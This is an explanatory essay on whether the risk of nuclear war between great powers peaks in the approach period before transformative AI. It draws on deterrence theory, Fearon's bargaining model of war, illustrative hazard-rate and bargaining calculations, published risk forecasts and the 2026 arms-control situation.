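# Whether Nuclear War Risk Peaks Before Transformative AI

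## The claim and the ideas behind it

Some strategists argue that the danger of nuclear war between great powers will be highest in the last years before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. In this approach period, leaders believe AGI is near, but no state yet has it in wide use. The first state to build AGI might gain a lead that no rival could close. A government that expected to come second would have a reason to fight while it still could, and the leading government would have a reason to expect that attack. In their view, the danger falls once AGI exists, because either the contest is over or the new AI helps governments keep the peace. Nuclear risk would therefore peak before transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on the economy and on power are comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution.

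No state has yet gone through the full lead-up to transformative AI, so nobody can test the claim directly. The claim combines Cold War thinking about deterrence with newer forecasts about AI, and its reliability depends on both.

### How nuclear weapons deter, and how deterrence fails

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes it as central to keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war, because whichever side attacked could expect the other to destroy it in return. Deterrence depends less on the number of warheads than on whether enough of them would survive a first strike. A state that kept all its missiles in a few known places could lose them in the first hour, so its threats would not deter an attacker. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate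 with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. States protect it by putting missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, which are hard to find.

A disarming first strike aims to destroy or disable an enemy's nuclear forces before they can fire. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace assessed several ways AI might make such a strike possible. AI might find all the weapons so that an attacker could hit them at once, it might disable the networks that carry launch orders, or it might improve missile defences enough to stop any weapons that survived. Lalwani and Winter-Levy also think AI could make nuclear rivalry far more dangerous even if deterrence survives, by encouraging arms races and riskier postures and by giving leaders less time to respond.

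Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a confrontation gains by striking first. It can fail even when nobody wants a war. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, an online digest of the economist's book, explains that if one side becomes too good at surprise attack, the other may strike first to avoid losing its weapons. Suppose two states in a standoff both believe that whoever fires first will destroy most of the other's missiles. Each has a reason to fire, and each knows that the other has the same reason. Their belief creates the danger even if the missiles are not really vulnerable. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply this point to AI in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, arguing that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to launch.

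Strategists distinguish two motives for attacking first. A state attacks preemptively when it believes the enemy is about to strike, perhaps within hours. It attacks preventively when it believes the balance of power will shift against it, even if the enemy has no plan to attack. The argument about AGI starts from the preventive motive, because a lagging government fears its own future weakness. A war that began this way could still turn nuclear through preemption. A limited attack on a rival's data centres would put both nuclear forces on alert, and each side would then watch for signs of the other's launch.

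### AGI, superintelligence and decisive advantage

Authors differ on how capable a system must be to count as AGI. Rendall and colleagues set a high bar, requiring it to perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave an even chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that expected dates have quickly moved closer since then, with many people now expecting AGI within a decade and a few maintaining that it is already here. The dates of the approach period therefore vary with the technical definition used, and the definition that matters for the risk of war is the one leaders have in mind.

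Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly all cognitive tasks, including strategy and research. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. People disagree about how fast it would be. Those who expect a fast takeoff usually argue that AI able to do AI research would help build better AI, which would then do that research even better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the field much of this vocabulary, described a fast takeoff as taking hours, days or weeks and a slow one as taking many years or decades.

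A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on every rival, including nuclear-armed ones. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that dominating others may be much harder than threatening to destroy them, and may require safety from any attack they could make now or later. The United States and Russia can each destroy the other today, but neither can dominate the other. A state that wanted a decisive advantage over a nuclear power would need some way to counter that power's second strike.

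*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes how a small lead might grow that large. One side automates AI research and its lead widens quickly. It uses the lead to interfere with its rivals' AI projects, then builds up an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage, perhaps including new "wonder weapons". Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* accepts that such weapons are possible but cautions that the comparison with the atomic bomb may exaggerate how quickly superintelligence would take effect. The timing matters because a rival has an obvious reason to risk nuclear war now if it expects to be helpless next month, but not if it expects to be poorer and weaker in fifteen years.

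### Three versions of the claim

The claim that nuclear risk peaks before transformative AI can mean at least three things. The weakest version is that the yearly risk of nuclear war rises as AGI nears. A stronger version is that the yearly risk is higher in the years leading up to AGI than afterwards. The strongest is that a large share of this century's nuclear risk falls in those years. Each version can be true while the next is false, as invented figures show. The figures use the hazard rate, which is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before.

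Suppose the hazard rate for nuclear war is 0.5% today and climbs to 1% in the last years before AGI. AGI then makes missile submarines easy to track, and the rate settles at 2%. In this scenario, the modest version of the claim is true because risk rises as AGI approaches, but risk doesn't peak before AGI because it is higher afterward.

Nuclear war risk can peak only if something later brings it down. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* draws a parallel with the years after 1945, when the destabilising pursuit of nuclear monopoly eventually gave way to the stability of mutual assured destruction. The article's equivalent for AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed regime in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence. This complicates the case for a peak, because MAIM would have to work before superintelligence arrived and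 so might hold risk down in the very years when the peak is supposed to occur.

Now suppose that the rate does fall back, from 1% during a five-year approach period to 0.5% for the remaining 69 years of the century. The rate peaks in the approach period, but those five years account for only about 15% of the century's total risk. They would account for half only if their hazard rate were 5%, ten times the starting figure.

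A large share of the century's risk does not prove a peak either. If leaders believed for thirty years that AGI was imminent, and the risk stayed constant at 0.5% a year, those years would hold about 45% of the century's risk simply because the period was so long.

Specialists have not settled where the greatest risks come from. The essays in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether they come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the speed and competitiveness of the race itself. Someone who blames the race could accept that risk is rising now and still expect it to stay high as long as the race continues, including after the first AGI.

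### From Bostrom to Cotton-Barratt

The fear that AI could give one state a decisive lead is older than the claim that nuclear war risk peaks before transformative AI. Shulman (2011) compared a race to superintelligence with the race to the atomic bomb and noted that small differences in research progress could produce massive military disparities. He argued that states would gain more from an agreement to control AI than from nuclear treaties, but would find it harder to reach.

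Bostrom looked at six technologies that the great powers had competed to develop, from the fission bomb to the multiple-warhead missile, and found that the runner-up had trailed the leader by between about one and sixty months. In a fast takeoff, even a gap of a few months would let the leader finish before anyone else had started. A slower takeoff might have the same result. In one of Bostrom's examples, a project takes nine months to go from human-level AI to a system that drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A rival six months behind is still three months short of that turning point when the leader finishes.

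Bostrom's 2014 book discusses war in a passage on the dangers of racing. If two nations are competing for superintelligence and one visibly pulls ahead, the laggard might launch a desperate strike rather than wait for defeat, and the leader, foreseeing this, might strike first. The passage therefore already describes both a preventive attack by the laggard and a preemptive one by the leader. Bostrom thought that a clash between powerful states could be bloody, and that even a "surgical strike" on an AI project might set off a larger confrontation. He did not claim that the risk of war peaks before superintelligence, and he neither estimated a yearly risk nor compared the years before and after. He also expected most of the harm from racing to come from neglected safety precautions rather than open conflict.

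The researcher Miles Brundage raised an early reservation that still applies. In *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's notes on Bostrom's book, he remarked that many of Bostrom's proposals depend on AI being easy to improve, which is not obvious, and that Bostrom's simple model of an arms race probably fits reality poorly. If progress is slow and difficult, a six-month lead gives much less of an advantage, and the case for a desperate strike is weaker.

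Owen Cotton-Barratt's *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (2024) focuses on nuclear war itself. He uses "takeoff" to mean the automation of scientific and technological research, which would speed up technology in general, including weapons. He starts from the assumption that we know almost nothing about the effect on nuclear risk. Powerful AI could upset the present balance, and for all anyone knows, it is as likely to cut the yearly risk of nuclear war tenfold as to raise it tenfold. Because the risk already seems fairly low, a tenfold cut would reduce it only slightly in absolute terms, while a tenfold rise would add much more. If the two are equally likely, the expected yearly risk is about five times the current one.

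To say more, Cotton-Barratt turns to the political scientist James Fearon's account of why wars happen. War is wasteful, so for any war there should be some settlement that would have left both sides better off. Fearon identified three obstacles that could keep rational states from reaching it:

- A commitment problem is a state's inability to promise credibly that it will not exploit power it gains later.
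- Private information causes trouble when each side thinks it is stronger and neither can believe what the other reports about itself.
- An indivisible issue is one that the parties cannot split or trade away.

Cotton-Barratt expects rapid change to cause harm mainly through the commitment problem. States keep many of their promises today because they will deal with each other again and can punish cheating. A state that got far enough ahead, especially with technology its rivals did not know about, could take control and leave nobody able to punish it. A state that is behind can foresee this and may decide that war now is its best option. Similarly, if a technology that would permit a disarming first strike on nuclear forces is on its way, the incentive to attack can appear before the technology does. And if weapons come to favour the attacker, even a state that is well ahead might strike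 to stop a rival from developing them.

Faster progress also gives states more secrets, and more valuable ones. A government with a hidden military advantage cannot demonstrate it on a small scale without teaching its enemy how to respond, so the enemy keeps underestimating it. A government may also wrongly fear that a rival's research lead is insurmountable. Cotton-Barratt, like Fearon, thinks indivisible issues matter less, although AI could create a few. For example, one power might reject powerful AI altogether while another insists on building it, or they might clash over whether anyone may create systems that could suffer.

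The first irrational reason for war is error. During a takeoff, leaders under stress would have to judge weapons they barely understood, and others expected within the year, with no similar episode to learn from. They might wrongly conclude that attacking made sense in their situation, or that the other side had become too reckless to leave alone. Moral revulsion at starting a nuclear war would discourage them, but Cotton-Barratt thinks it is too weak to rely on. A second reason is that some leaders would benefit from a war and escape its harms. He is unsure that takeoff would change this much, but he notes that a dictator might hope to rule through AI without human support, and that events in a democracy might move faster than elections. National pride is a contributing cause. It narrows the range of outcomes a country will accept, and it could block a deal that required giving up some sovereignty.

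Cotton-Barratt sorts these dangers into two groups. In "fundamental instability", no peaceful arrangement exists that every party has an interest in keeping. In a "failure to navigate", such an arrangement exists but leaders miss it. AI might eventually help with both, for example by inspecting arms or refereeing treaties, but he expects the risk to rise before such tools are strong and trusted enough to use. Developing them faster could shorten the dangerous period.

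That expectation is the closest the essay comes to predicting a peak, and it does not place the peak before AGI. Cotton-Barratt writes that risk will increase as the world comes to "approach and pass through" takeoff, and takeoff, the automation of research, starts with AI that is already highly capable. The only part of the argument that clearly applies to the years before AGI is that states may attack because of what they see coming. The decline depends on governments trusting AI with inspections and treaties, and that trust could take years to build after the first AGI is in use. Some of the danger might never decline on its own, because if new weapons permanently eliminated second-strike capability, the fundamental instability would last as long as the weapons did.

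## What a peak in nuclear risk would look like in numbers

How much of this century's nuclear risk falls before AGI depends partly on how dangerous those years are and partly on how safe the later ones turn out to be. If the hazard rate in a given year is h, the chance of getting through that year without nuclear war is very nearly exp(−h). To get through many years the world has to get through each of them, so the chances multiply and the rates in the exponent add up. The chance of at least one nuclear war over the whole period is therefore:

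1 − exp(−H)

H is the total hazard, the sum of all the yearly rates. The approach period's share is the sum of its yearly rates divided by H.

This example covers the 74 years from 2027 to 2100. It uses an invented baseline risk of 0.5% a year and an approach period that covers the first eight years. If AI doesn't change the risk, H is 0.37 and the chance of nuclear war by 2100 is about 31%. The table compares this case with three others.

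| Yearly rate, 2027–2034 | Yearly rate, 2035–2100 | Chance of nuclear war by 2100 | Share of total hazard in the first eight years | If war comes by 2100, chance it comes in the first eight years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 31% | 11% | 13% |
| 2.5% | 0.5% | 41% | 38% | 44% |
| 2.5% | 0.1% | 23% | 75% | 78% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 10% | 38% | 39% |

If the risk rises fivefold during the eight-year approach period and then returns to baseline, 38% of the hazard falls in those eight years. The share is the same if the risk never rises but later falls to a fifth of its present level. The share depends only on the ratio between the early rate and the later one, so what follows AGI matters as much as the height of the peak.

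The share is a poor measure of danger. Of the two cases with a 38% share, the first has a 41% chance of nuclear war this century and the second has a 10% chance. A government deciding how much to spend on safety in the approach period should care more about the hazard in those years than about the share, and that hazard is five times larger in the first case.

The last column of the table gives the chance that the first war falls in the approach period, if a war happens at all. This chance is higher than the share of hazard because once an early war has happened, a later one can't be the first.

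Yearly rates also don't show how much the risk can vary within a year. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, cites President Kennedy's guess that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 carried a one-in-three chance of nuclear war. If that guess is right, the crisis alone carried a hazard of about 0.41, more than the 74-year total at 0.5% a year. If most of the risk comes in crises, a peak before AGI could consist of one or two months of very high risk.

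### Four possible shapes

The hazard rate could follow at least four paths as AGI arrives:

- It peaks before arrival. The rate climbs as leaders come to expect AGI, reaches its highest point before any state has AGI in wide use, and then falls.
- It peaks after arrival. The rate keeps climbing once AGI exists, perhaps because new weapons take years to build, and falls only later.
- It rises and stays high. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, describe dangers that fit this path. They argue that current AI can already amplify leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and flood decision-makers with information during a crisis. None of that requires a race to AGI, and none of it would obviously stop when the race ended.
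- It shows no visible change. AI has some effect, but wars, treaties and changes of leadership matter so much more that nobody can pick it out.

The first three paths look the same before AGI arrives. Even an observer who somehow knew that the rate had tripled by 2030 could rule out only the last path. A fall in the rate soon after AGI arrives would suggest an early peak. If the rate kept climbing instead, the observer could rule out an early peak but might have to wait decades for a decline that would distinguish a late peak from a lasting rise.

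Getting through the approach period without nuclear war would be very weak evidence against a peak, because we can observe only whether a war happens, not the underlying rate. Eight years without nuclear war are 96% likely at an annual rate of 0.5% and still 82% likely at 2.5%. Someone who initially considered those two rates equally likely should be only 54% confident in the lower one after eight years without nuclear war.

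Events short of nuclear war are more informative because there are more of them. Bunn divides the path to nuclear war into three steps, from peace to crisis, then to conflict, then to nuclear use. If risk peaks before arrival, militarised crises between the states competing for AGI should become more frequent or more severe in the approach period and then ease off. Alert levels and nuclear threats should rise and fall in the same way, and leaders would mention AI when explaining why they cannot wait.

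### Estimates of the present risk

Published estimates of today's risk range from about 0.05% to 2% a year, though they rarely measure the same event. The highest recent figure comes from the Nobel physicist David Gross, in a 2026 Live Science interview summarized in Particle.news' *Nobel Physicist David Gross Puts Nuclear-War Risk at 2% a Year*. Gross called the number crude and based it on eroding arms control, the war in Europe, strikes on Iran and close calls between India and Pakistan. He also gave a time frame of roughly 35 years, over which a 2% yearly risk adds up to an even chance of war. If that risk continued for the 74 years to 2100, nuclear war would be about 77% likely. Bunn uses 0.1% a year to show how even a small risk accumulates, and over the same period it comes to about 7%.

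The most careful estimates are now two years old and predate the end of the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year span by 2045. The median was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, or roughly 0.24% and 0.05% a year if the risk is spread evenly over the period. The middle half of the experts ranged from 1% to 18.5%. A sample of the American public had a median of 10%, or about 0.5% a year.

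Earlier forecasts varied even more, partly because they concerned different events. Williams and colleagues converted several of them to yearly rates. In 2005, 79 security specialists put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20%, or 2.2% a year. Fifty specialists in 2015 put the risk of a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War at 0.45% a year. In 2022, superforecasters put the risk of nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity at about 0.05% a year. The same year, in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a team of professional forecasters writing for the forecasting platform Metaculus gave a 0.35% chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin in 2022.

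Officials have sometimes estimated the risk for a particular crisis instead. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), US intelligence in autumn 2022 put the chance of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons at 50% if Ukrainian forces encircled its troops in Kherson. Bunn also reports a 50% estimate, but says the trigger was a threat to Crimea. Either way, the estimate applied only if a particular battlefield event happened, and it concerned limited use rather than general war.

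There is little to check these numbers against. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*, a scholarly review, concludes that likelihood assessments rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most evidence that skilled forecasters are accurate comes from questions about the next one to six months. *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, the Belfer Center's announcement of a seminar on the survey, presents such forecasting as a complement to formal models, scenarios and wargames, which have their own limits.

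Two prominent warnings from 2026 are not probabilities. The Doomsday Clock is a symbol, and it now stands at 85 seconds to midnight, its closest setting ever according to Carnegie Corporation of New York. Benton (2026) reports in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* that a Lancet commission put those two dangers at the top of a list of 17 threats to health. The commission compared the threats by years of healthy life lost, which combines how likely each one is with how much harm it would do.

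Forecasters disagree so much that a peak in nuclear risk would be hard to detect from their estimates. In the 2024 survey, experts and superforecasters answered the same question in the same months, and their medians differed by a factor of five, which is as large as the whole rise in the worked example. To detect a peak from forecasts, researchers would need to ask the same people the same question year after year.

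Forecasters on Metaculus seem to expect a higher risk of nuclear attack in the next decade or two than later in the century. The evidence is a question about when the first offensive nuclear detonation will occur, assuming at least one occurs by 2100, which is listed alongside *If there's a fatality from an offensive nuclear detonation by 2024* (2021). In late 2025 the median answer of 23 forecasters was November 2035. A year earlier, Metaculus had shown May 2037. If the risk were constant at 0.5% a year, the median date would be around 2059, and the constant rate would have to be about 7% for the median to fall in 2035. However, there are few forecasters, and the war in Ukraine could explain their answer as well as AI could.

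Few forecasts estimate how much AI itself adds to the risk. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) leaned towards a 30% chance of a Chinese attack on Taiwan and a 10% chance of a global war by the early 2040s. If the world were on course for transformative AGI, they put the chance of severe war by 2042 at 40%, because rivals would have more reason to fight and AI could upset the balance of power. They called this adjustment substantial, but it raises the total hazard by a factor of 1.4 at most, compared with fivefold in the example. Their estimate also covers any severe war, nuclear or not, and they attributed most of it to Taiwan.

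### The nuclear situation in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had held each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, according to RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026). Russia offered to keep observing the main limits while the two countries worked on a replacement, but President Trump turned the offer down, Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The American administration wants a new agreement that includes China, but it is not negotiating with Russia or China.

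The treaty's end removed inspections and data exchanges as well as the cap, and the Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA, 2026) warns that the resulting distrust could lead to covert build-ups and miscalculation. In the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, analysts expected that failure to agree on limits would push both sides to plan for the worst case and expand their forces.

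China has more than doubled its arsenal since 2019, and the US Defense Department expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030 (Zhang 2026, *China's Nuclear Buildup*). Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*) put the present total at about 600, while the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counts 620 (Choi 2026, *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*). Worldwide, SIPRI counted 12,187 warheads in June, slightly fewer than a year before, but found that states were taking weapons out of storage and putting them on delivery systems. Its director told AFP that the danger was rising despite the lower total (*World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn*).

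A project paper from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes governments investing in deterrence instead of cooperation. The United States is pursuing "Golden Dome", a large expansion of its air and missile defences, which a rival could see as a threat to its own ability to retaliate. France plans to enlarge its arsenal. India and Pakistan fought for several days in May 2025, and Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan. In May 2026 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) failed to agree on an outcome document at their five-yearly review conference, even after the chair had cut the draft to the treaty's most basic principles.

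The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Cole that China had avoided committing to three-way negotiations it considers unfair (*Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit*, 2026).

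### Why other causes could look like an AI effect

The main developments have explanations other than AI, but because AI is advancing quickly at the same time, someone comparing nuclear risk in 2020 and 2030 could easily attribute the difference to it. Perry World House attributes the failure to extend New START largely to the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's build-up. Zhang argues from Chinese sources that, since the 1960s, the size of China's nuclear force has depended on whom its leaders see as their main adversary. On that account, the present expansion continues a long-standing strategy against a new adversary.

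Other conflicts could sharply raise the risk even if AI played no part. In the 2024 survey, the median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and would more than double their forecast of nuclear catastrophe if that happened. They would roughly triple the forecast if Russia and the United States fought each other. In *Expert Survey of Conflict Risk* (Bormann 2025), 210 scholars at German universities gave a median 15% chance of war between Russia and a European Union state within five years.

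Suppose the loss of treaties and the Chinese build-up raise the yearly risk from 0.5% to 1%, and fear of losing the AGI race adds another 0.5 percentage points. The risk has tripled, but AI accounts for only half of the increase. A fall in risk can also be wrongly attributed to AI. If the great powers signed a new arms treaty shortly after the first AGI appeared, the rate might drop for reasons unrelated to AI, and the curve would look exactly like a peak before arrival.

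The risk of nuclear war should be compared with what it would have been if AGI had not been approaching. Nobody can measure that directly, but the location of any increase offers a clue. Participants in the 2024 survey spread the risk fairly evenly across five rivalries, including those between India and Pakistan and on the Korean peninsula. Few of the states in those rivalries are serious contenders to build AGI first. If the risk grew as fast in South Asia and Korea as it did between the United States and China, an AGI race would be an unlikely main cause. If the increase were confined to the leading AI powers and sped up when one of them seemed about to pull ahead, it would be much harder to attribute to the end of New START.

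## Why a state might fight before a rival gets ahead

An AGI race can raise the risk of nuclear war only if some government would rather fight now than live with a stronger rival later. The bargaining theory of war is an attempt to explain when a rational government would make that choice. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and the war would do 10 worth of damage to each. Fighting is then worth 40 to each side. Both would do better with a peaceful split that gives each 50, or with any other split that leaves each with more than 40, so the theory has to explain why they would ever fight.

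Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that the usual explanations don't show why two states fail to reach a deal that would spare them both the damage of a war. The lack of a world government explains only why nobody stops a state from attacking. The common idea that a declining state attacks because its position is getting worse doesn't explain the failure either. The rising state doesn't want a war while it is still weak, so it should offer concessions, and the declining state should accept them.

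Of Fearon's three obstacles to a settlement, the commitment problem bears most directly on AGI. Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that this problem also explains wars over things that can't be divided. Two states that want the same holy site could draw lots for it, with the same odds of winning as in a war, and avoid the losses from fighting. They fight instead because nobody can make the loser of the draw accept the result.

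### How a shift in power leads to war

A declining state can still expect to gain a lot by fighting now, so its rival must offer at least as much to keep the peace. If most of the value at stake lies in the future, the rival cannot offer enough now and must also promise a share of what comes later. But once the rival is stronger, it will do better by breaking that promise than by keeping it. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, says that both governments would prefer a guarantee to a war but know in advance that the guarantee would be worthless.

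In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. This can happen even if neither side has misjudged the other and the declining state doesn't expect an invasion.

The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. Powell showed that bargaining breaks down when the change in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus from peace, which is what remains after each side gets as much as it could by fighting. If power shifts slowly, the two sides can adjust their bargain a little at a time.

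Powell found the same mechanism behind preemptive attacks. If striking first brings a large advantage, a state that waits gives that advantage to its enemy. If war destroys a tenth of what is at stake, Powell's condition implies that no bargain between patient states will hold when attacking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than about 11 percentage points.

### A worked example

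In a simple example with illustrative numbers, a declining state and a rising one are competing for something worth 1 in the present and 9 in the future, because the future lasts much longer. If they fight now, the winner takes all 10. The declining state has a 0.5 chance of winning, so its expected gain from war is 5, minus whatever it loses in the fighting.

If it waits, the most its rival can give it today is 1. Let q be the declining state's chance of winning a war later. The rising state could then expect to win 9 × (1 − q) by fighting, so it won't settle for less, and the declining state can't count on more than 9q. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 9q, and war pays when:

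5 − cost > 1 + 9q

or, rearranged:

cost < 4 − 9q

The table shows the result for several values of q. Its last column applies the same condition to a limited attack on the rival's AI programme that might escalate to nuclear war. In that column, the attacker's loss from a nuclear war is 50, five times the value of everything in dispute, and its other losses from the attack are 0.5.

| Chance of winning later (q) | Most that waiting is worth | War pays if it costs less than | Highest nuclear risk the attacker accepts |
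|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 3.4% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 1.6% |
| 0.4 | 4.6 | 0.4 | No attack |

A state that has a 0.5 chance of winning now but expects to have none later will fight at any cost below 4. If it expects its chance to fall only to 0.4, it will fight only at a cost below 0.4. If its later chance, q, is above about 0.44, it won't fight even at zero cost, because the concession it gets today makes up for the decline.

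If n is the chance that the attack turns nuclear, its expected cost is 0.5 + 50n. When q is zero, this stays below 4 as long as n is below 7%. When q is 0.4, the other costs are too high even if n is zero. These results depend heavily on how leaders value nuclear destruction. If they put the cost of nuclear war at 500 instead of 50, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 7% to 0.7%.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a nuclear standoff with an AGI race in a formal model. The worse a nuclear war would be, the less attractive a first strike becomes, but the severity of an AGI disaster doesn't affect a state's decision to deploy, because holding back doesn't make the disaster any less likely. If that is right, fear of nuclear war could deter an attack without stopping the race, so the motive to attack would remain.

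The example also assumes that the rising state could win a later war without suffering any losses. In Powell's model, a later war is as destructive as a war now, so even a much stronger state will concede something to avoid it. His condition implies that if war destroys half of what is at stake, patient states never fight a preventive war, no matter how far power shifts. A decisive strategic advantage would remove this protection because its holder could win with few losses.

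Fearon's assumption that the rising state gets everything the two sides gain by avoiding the later war has the opposite effect, because it makes waiting less attractive to the declining state. Suppose that q is 0.4 and a later war would do 1 unit of damage to each side. The declining state never attacks if it gets those gains, but if the rising state gets them, the declining state attacks whenever war now would do it less than 1.4 units of damage.

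The model treats each state as a single decision-maker who knows the odds, so it leaves out factions, panics and faulty intelligence. The declining state can only fight or wait, although a real one could also race harder, steal its rival's work or look for allies. The rising state can offer compensation but can't share the AI itself, even though sharing it would directly reduce the shift in power. The model also assumes that war settles everything permanently, whereas a raid on data centres might delay the rival by only a year.

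Even a more detailed model would not predict particular wars. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### From territory to superintelligence

Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to a race for superintelligence and finds both private information and a commitment problem. Satellites can show how large a rival's data centres are, but not which algorithms run inside them. Outsiders will know even less if companies stop releasing their best models. Well-placed spies could supply some of the missing information.

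Delaney worries more about the commitment problem because, as Cotton-Barratt argued, nobody could punish a state that broke its promises after pulling far enough ahead. Delaney thinks other countries would much prefer a rival's superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war if the rival could guarantee that it would share the new wealth and leave them alone.

Delaney suggests that greater openness about AI capabilities would probably reduce the danger, but admits that it could backfire if a government learned something alarming. Powell's reading of the 1930s supports that caution, since Britain made concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted and became more willing to fight as his aims became clearer. Better information prevents a war only if there is a settlement that both sides would accept and keep.

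*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses similar reasoning to argue against a US race for superintelligence. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to protect themselves. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, then point out that they also apply to China and Russia, which would see an American project as a threat to their survival and have a reason to attack it.

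An all-out attack would invite the destruction the attacker was trying to escape. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect a limited attack, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or possibly tactical nuclear weapons. The attacker would be counting on the United States to hold back because it also wanted to avoid nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman add that non-nuclear options might make an attack more likely, because they seem less likely to provoke full retaliation. In the worked example, this means a lower n, which can make an attack worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be.

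They consider three ways that a state might race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is. But the case for racing assumes that they do, since otherwise there would be nobody to race.
- It might hide how close it was. Katzke and Futerman doubt this is possible for a project that needs so much energy, equipment and staff, and note that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
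- Its rivals might think they could still win. They would then have less reason to attack, but the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

Espionage creates a further dilemma for the leading state. The leader gains little from racing if rivals can keep up by stealing its results, but rivals that can't steal them have more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same.

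*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how supporters of racing see the same choice. In their view, racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint only 3, so each state races whatever it expects the other to do. Supporters and opponents of racing disagree about whether winning alone would be better than nobody racing, and the danger of war is one reason to think it wouldn't be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds in a formal model that a moratorium on superintelligence need not go against a state's interests.

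The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is strongest against people who want to race because they think superintelligence will be decisive. It is much weaker against someone who expects large but gradual gains from AI, since Katzke and Futerman themselves say that rivals could keep up with gradual progress. They also have little direct evidence of how governments would behave. They cite a war game in which the runners-up regularly went to war with the leader, but governments might act differently because, unlike the players, they would be risking their own cities.

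### The Cuban comparison

Rendall and colleagues also oppose a race, but they see several reasons to doubt that it would cause a preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers who have never dealt with anything like it may dismiss it as science fiction. That complacency is bad for safety, but it could make war less likely. An attacker might also be unable to eliminate its rival's programme. Cyberattacks may not be enough, and the leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless.

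Even so, they don't rule it out. They compare the situation with the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war, and suggest that a government might take that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly.

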